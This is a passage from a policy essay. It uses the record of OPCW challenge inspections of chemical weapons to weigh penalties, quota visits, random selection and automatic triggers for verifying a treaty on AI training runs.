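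Inspectors gained better access only after the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in late 2024. The new government helped the OPCW re-establish a continuous presence in October 2025 (OPCW, 2026). The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026.

Those who accuse Russia of using chemical weapons have relied on laboratory tests and written questions. In 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The OPCW confirmed which agent it was, but Masterson (2021) notes in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* that the OPCW never formally investigated Russia. When the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a similar poison in 2020, doctors treated him in Berlin,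 and Germany invited an OPCW team to take samples there.

In October 2021, 45 states used Article IX to demand an explanation from Russia within ten days. Russia replied with its own questions and more than 230 pages of mostly official correspondence, according to *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* (Quinn, 2021), and the two sides disagreed on the basic facts.

Much the same happened in 2026. In February, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accused Russia of killing Navalny with epibatidine, a rare frog toxin. Russia denied it, as Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026) reports. The five countries formally requested clarification on 5 March, and Russia answered on 13 March. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France was still pursuing the matter in May.

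Ukraine has recorded more than 12,500 cases in which Russian forces used munitions containing hazardous chemicals, according to LB.ua's *Росія понад 125 тисячі разів застосовувала боєприпаси з хімічними речовинами* (2026). Three OPCW missions found riot control agents, such as tear gas, in samples that Ukraine supplied. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of these agents as a method of warfare. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (November 2026), Britain endorsed Ukraine's own investigation and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible.

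### Why states held back

There is little direct evidence that states feared a finding of abuse. Tucker listed political considerations, the protection of intelligence sources and the risk of retaliation as influences on the timing and target of a first request, but did not mention the abuse clause. No state has ever made a request, so the Executive Council has never applied the clause, and any effect on honest or dishonest states can only be inferred. Under the convention, an abuser also risks little more than having to pay for the inspection, so its record is not evidence of how states would react to a penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars.

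Tucker and Asada both thought that states might fear a retaliatory inspection. Russia's response to the 45 states and its behaviour in 2026 support this view. While Western governments were questioning Russia about Navalny, its envoy accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals and pressed the OPCW to act on a Russian request for technical assistance, according to TASS's *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*. But fear of a counter-inspection can't have been decisive over Syria, because the United States, France and Britain accepted the much greater risks of a military strike.

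Greengarden suggests that states could reduce this risk by making a joint request, so that no single accuser becomes the obvious target. He also expects the council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. That expectation seems too optimistic. As he points out, a few friendly council members would be enough to stop the council from blocking an American request, and the same voting rule would protect a Syrian one.

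The fear of exposing intelligence sources fits the Iranian case best. Greengarden considers it less important in Syria, where victims and witnesses posted thousands of videos of the attacks. But a video of an attack doesn't show where the weapon was made or stored. A challenge inspection needs a particular site, and the evidence for that site may well be secret.

An inspection that finds nothing can also leave the accuser worse off. Asada warned that it might clear a state that other states still doubted. Laura Holgate, a former White House official, similarly said that if investigators sent to Syria found nothing, Russia could use the result to discredit the OPCW.

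The Barzah research centre shows why this worry is reasonable. OPCW inspectors visited it twice in 2017 and found no listed chemicals and no prohibited activity. Syria had postponed the first visit, which gave it more than five weeks to prepare. The clean result did not convince the United States, France and Britain, which bombed the centre five months after the second visit. Greengarden replies that the convention allows a state to request another inspection after a fruitless one. It does, but each clean result would make the next request harder to justify.

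Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari give a different explanation in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, which grew out of a research event organised by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. They argue that states don't request challenge inspections when a violator has a great power as its patron. They do not list the cases behind this claim, and the voting record only partly supports it.

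Syria's protectors could not have stopped an inspection in 2018, because by Greengarden's count at least 12 council members had condemned Syria and supported the airstrikes, enough to defeat any attempt to block a request. Russia has since lost its seat on the council. Interfax-Ukraine reported that in November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win one, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. Still, nobody has requested an inspection in Russia.

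A powerful ally is more useful to an accused state after the inspection. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. Russia and China also vetoed sanctions. If a guilty finding is unlikely to have consequences, other states have less reason to risk exposing their intelligence sources to get one. The accused state may also refuse to let inspectors in. Masterson reports that Syria had not given inspectors access to two sites that the OPCW's Executive Council ordered them to inspect in 2020.

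Finally, states often had easier ways to get what they wanted. The OPCW notes that members have asked for special missions instead, including in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and Britain. Informal questions have also resolved many doubts. According to Mathews, the United States told members in 2003 that it had used the convention's consultation procedures many times, "often with great success".

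This explanation works well for Salisbury, Navalny and Ukraine, where investigators could get samples without entering Russia, but less well for Iran, whose alleged weapons were on its own territory. A secret training run would be more like the Iranian case because most of the evidence is inside the suspected data centre. States would have fewer alternatives to a challenge inspection, so their other reasons for not requesting one would matter more.

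Holding back requests can also encourage violations. Masterson suggests that the lack of any precedent for a challenge inspection may have led Assad to conclude that he could keep and use some chemical weapons without much risk. This is speculation about his motives, but an AI developer could likewise conclude that violations carry little risk if nobody dared to request an inspection.

### What a penalty costs an honest state

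Suppose an honest state has a 2% chance of having its request wrongly ruled abusive. If the penalty is $450 million, as in the earlier example, making the request costs the state an expected 0.02 × $450 million = $9 million. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The requesting state bears this cost alone, but all members benefit when inspectors find a dangerous training run. If a small country values its own share of the benefit at $5 million, it will not request the inspection, even though the inspection is worth far more to the members as a whole.

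A small country might also care more about the worst case than the average. The United States could absorb a $450 million penalty, but a government with a modest budget might refuse to take even a 2% chance of one. Penalties could therefore deter states with no AI industry from making accusations, even though their accusations would be the least likely to have a commercial motive.

Lowering the penalty helps honest states but weakens deterrence, unless the treaty also reduces what an abuser gains or becomes better at exposing abuse. This table shows the smallest penalty that would deter the abuser in each case, and what it would cost an honest state:

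| Situation | Abuse that the panel proves | Honest requests it wrongly punishes | Penalty needed | Expected cost to an honest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 2% | $450 million | $9 million |
| The panel has better evidence | 50% | 2% | $90 million | $1.8 million |
| The panel is quicker to find abuse | 50% | 10% | $90 million | $9 million |
| The panel has better evidence, and other safeguards cut the abuser's expected gain to $3 million | 50% | 2% | $6 million | $120,000 |

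Evidence that separates honest requesters from abusive ones, such as files that requesters submit in advance, helps honest states. Also reducing the abuser's gain helps even more, as the last row shows. A panel that simply finds abuse more often does not help honest states, because it also makes more mistakes.

Automatically forfeiting a deposit whenever inspectors find nothing can cost honest states more than a rare penalty. Suppose inspectors find nothing in half of all honest cases, because the suspicion was wrong or the violator had removed the evidence. A state that forfeited a $50 million deposit each time would have an expected loss of $25 million per honest case, nearly three times the $9 million. If it instead forfeited a $5 million deposit only when a panel found its evidence baseless, and the panel made that mistake in 2% of honest cases, the expected loss would be $100,000.

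Joint requests would spread the cost further. If the 45 states that questioned Russia in 2021 had shared a $9 million expected penalty equally, each would have borne $200,000. The treaty should divide one penalty among joint requesters rather than fine each in full. Six states that conspired against a competitor would together still owe the full penalty.

### Inspections that need no accusation

States use inspections much more readily when a visit is not an accusation. By October 2017, the OPCW had carried out about 6,600 routine inspections, or more than 300 a year, but no challenge inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union let 30 American inspectors live beside a missile factory for years and check the vehicles that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

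New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, let each side make up to 18 inspections a year without giving a reason. Neither wanted to waste its allowance, and together they carried out 328 before the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted inspections in March 2020. That is almost exactly the maximum, since 36 inspections a year for nine years comes to 324.

Quotas make it easier to request an inspection, but they cannot make a state admit inspectors once it has decided to stop cooperating. Russia refused to let New START inspectors return in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired in early 2026 without renewal, as Ouvry, a maker of protective equipment, noted in an overview of disarmament treaties.

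The Vienna Document also allows visits without justification, up to three a year in each country. But it has many more participants than New START, and they compete for those visits, so a state that becomes suspicious in June might find none left.

These agreements suggest that an AI treaty should allow some inspections of registered data centres without any accusation. These inspections should not halt training, because it would cost developers far less if inspectors copied records and checked the chips while they were running.

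### Hiding suspicion among random visits

A treaty organisation can mix visits to suspected sites with visits to randomly chosen ones. Suppose it has 200 registered data centres and can visit 20 a year. If it chose all 20 at random, a suspected site would have only a 10% chance of a visit that year. If it reserved ten visits for suspected sites and chose the other ten at random, it could visit a suspected site promptly, and outsiders would know only that any particular visit had a 50% chance of being prompted by suspicion.

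The OPCW's experience shows why random choice alone is too slow. Mathews reports that by 2003, members had declared more than 4,000 plants in the convention's broadest category, but inspectors had visited only a little over 100 of them. The members wanted a selection method that would direct more visits to the most relevant plants.

Inspectors should be able to inspect the same site more than once, so that no developer can assume it is safe after a visit. The organisation must also keep the reason for each visit secret, even from most of its own staff, because a leak would turn a discreet check into a public accusation.

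If states can submit suspicions confidentially, a rival could name the same competitor every year without diplomatic consequences. This would not halt the competitor's training, but its engineers would have to spend time with inspectors, and secrets might leak. To limit this, the organisation could cap how many visits any one state's tips can trigger and require new evidence before it acts on a second tip about the same site.

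Random visits help little against hidden sites, because inspectors can only draw names from a list. A visit to an unregistered warehouse would immediately reveal that someone suspected it. The organisation could add some large buildings that use a lot of power to the draw, but most of their owners would have nothing to do with AI and would resent the intrusion.

### Letting the organisation start an inspection

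The head of the treaty organisation could instead request inspections in the organisation's own name. No single government would then have to make the accusation, reveal its interest or risk retaliation. The 2017 visits to Barzah were similar, since the Executive Council had ordered two inspections a year there. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from neutral staff are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. In their data on 33 arms control treaties, multilateral agreements relied on international inspectors about ten times as often as bilateral ones.

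But international officials can be as cautious as governments. Holgate's concern about finding nothing applied to the OPCW's own staff, who had their credibility to protect. An official might expect to lose the job for halting a large company's training run without good reason, but might never be criticised for ignoring a weak warning. The organisation would be more willing to act if its first step were only to preserve records and visit the site, and it decided separately whether to halt training.

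Governments can also pressure the organisation through its budget. Masterson describes how Russia, Iran and Syria opposed the OPCW's budget, and how Russia called the OPCW's team for identifying attackers illegitimate. According to Shorouk News, by November 2026 the United States, a founding supporter, had not paid most of its annual contribution of about €17 million. The Director-General warned that she might have to suspend some monitoring and destruction work in 2027. An AI treaty could protect inspections by holding a year's costs in reserve.

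A rival could avoid the penalties by passing false evidence to the organisation's staff and letting them request the inspection, so that it never appears as the accuser. The treaty should therefore penalise any state that knowingly submits false evidence, whoever makes the formal request. The staff would have to keep a confidential record of where each piece of evidence came from, which an independent panel could open if inspectors found nothing. Honest informants would still have some reason to worry about the panel, but much less than if they had to pay for every failed inspection.

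### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global monitoring network that would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and activity on cloud services, along with information that companies volunteer. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so the treaty would no longer depend on a state's willingness to accuse a powerful country or its friends.

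They leave calibrating these triggers to later work, and it would be difficult. Suppose the network monitors 1,000 sites, five of which are breaking the treaty. In a year, it detects 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent sites. It would produce 4.5 correct alarms and about ten false ones, so roughly 70% of its alarms would be wrong. If each false alarm stopped a one-gigawatt site for 84 hours, the halts would cost about $1.6 billion in total.

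The result would be much worse if the network tested every site weekly with the same 1% error rate, because it would raise more than 500 false alarms a year. After an alarm, the site should therefore have to preserve its records and be asked for an explanation. If the explanation is poor, inspectors could visit, but halting training should require further evidence.

A rival could deliberately set off a false alarm. It could rent chips in a competitor's data centre through a shell company and run a job that looked like prohibited training. It could also flood the competitor's service with requests to sharply increase the competitor's electricity use, or falsify sales records to suggest that the competitor had bought undeclared chips. Because nobody would have made an accusation, there would be no requester whose motives could be examined in the usual inquiry.

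The best protection is to require two kinds of data, such as electricity readings from the grid and records from the chips, so that a single rival could not easily manipulate both. The developer should also have a short time to show that a customer caused the anomaly. To do so, it would need to know who its large customers were, which would make shell companies harder to use.

A violator could also exploit the triggers. If it knew the thresholds, it could keep each site just below them. It could also set off false alarms at its own sites until inspectors stopped taking them seriously. Keeping the exact thresholds secret and changing them regularly would make this harder, though governments might hesitate to accept a rule they could not read.

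The organisation would need skilled, expensive people to tell a real violation from a faulty meter. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000–$130,000 a year, compared with $500,000–$3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. The OPCW also limits most inspectors to seven years, so it loses experience. An AI organisation with the same pay and time limit might struggle to tell which of its alarms were real.

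Automatic triggers work best for registered sites that already have meters and reporting duties. A hidden cluster might produce no data until an employee or a foreign intelligence service noticed it, and whoever did might trust only their own government with the evidence. So states would still need the right to request a challenge inspection themselves, at a price an honest government would risk.
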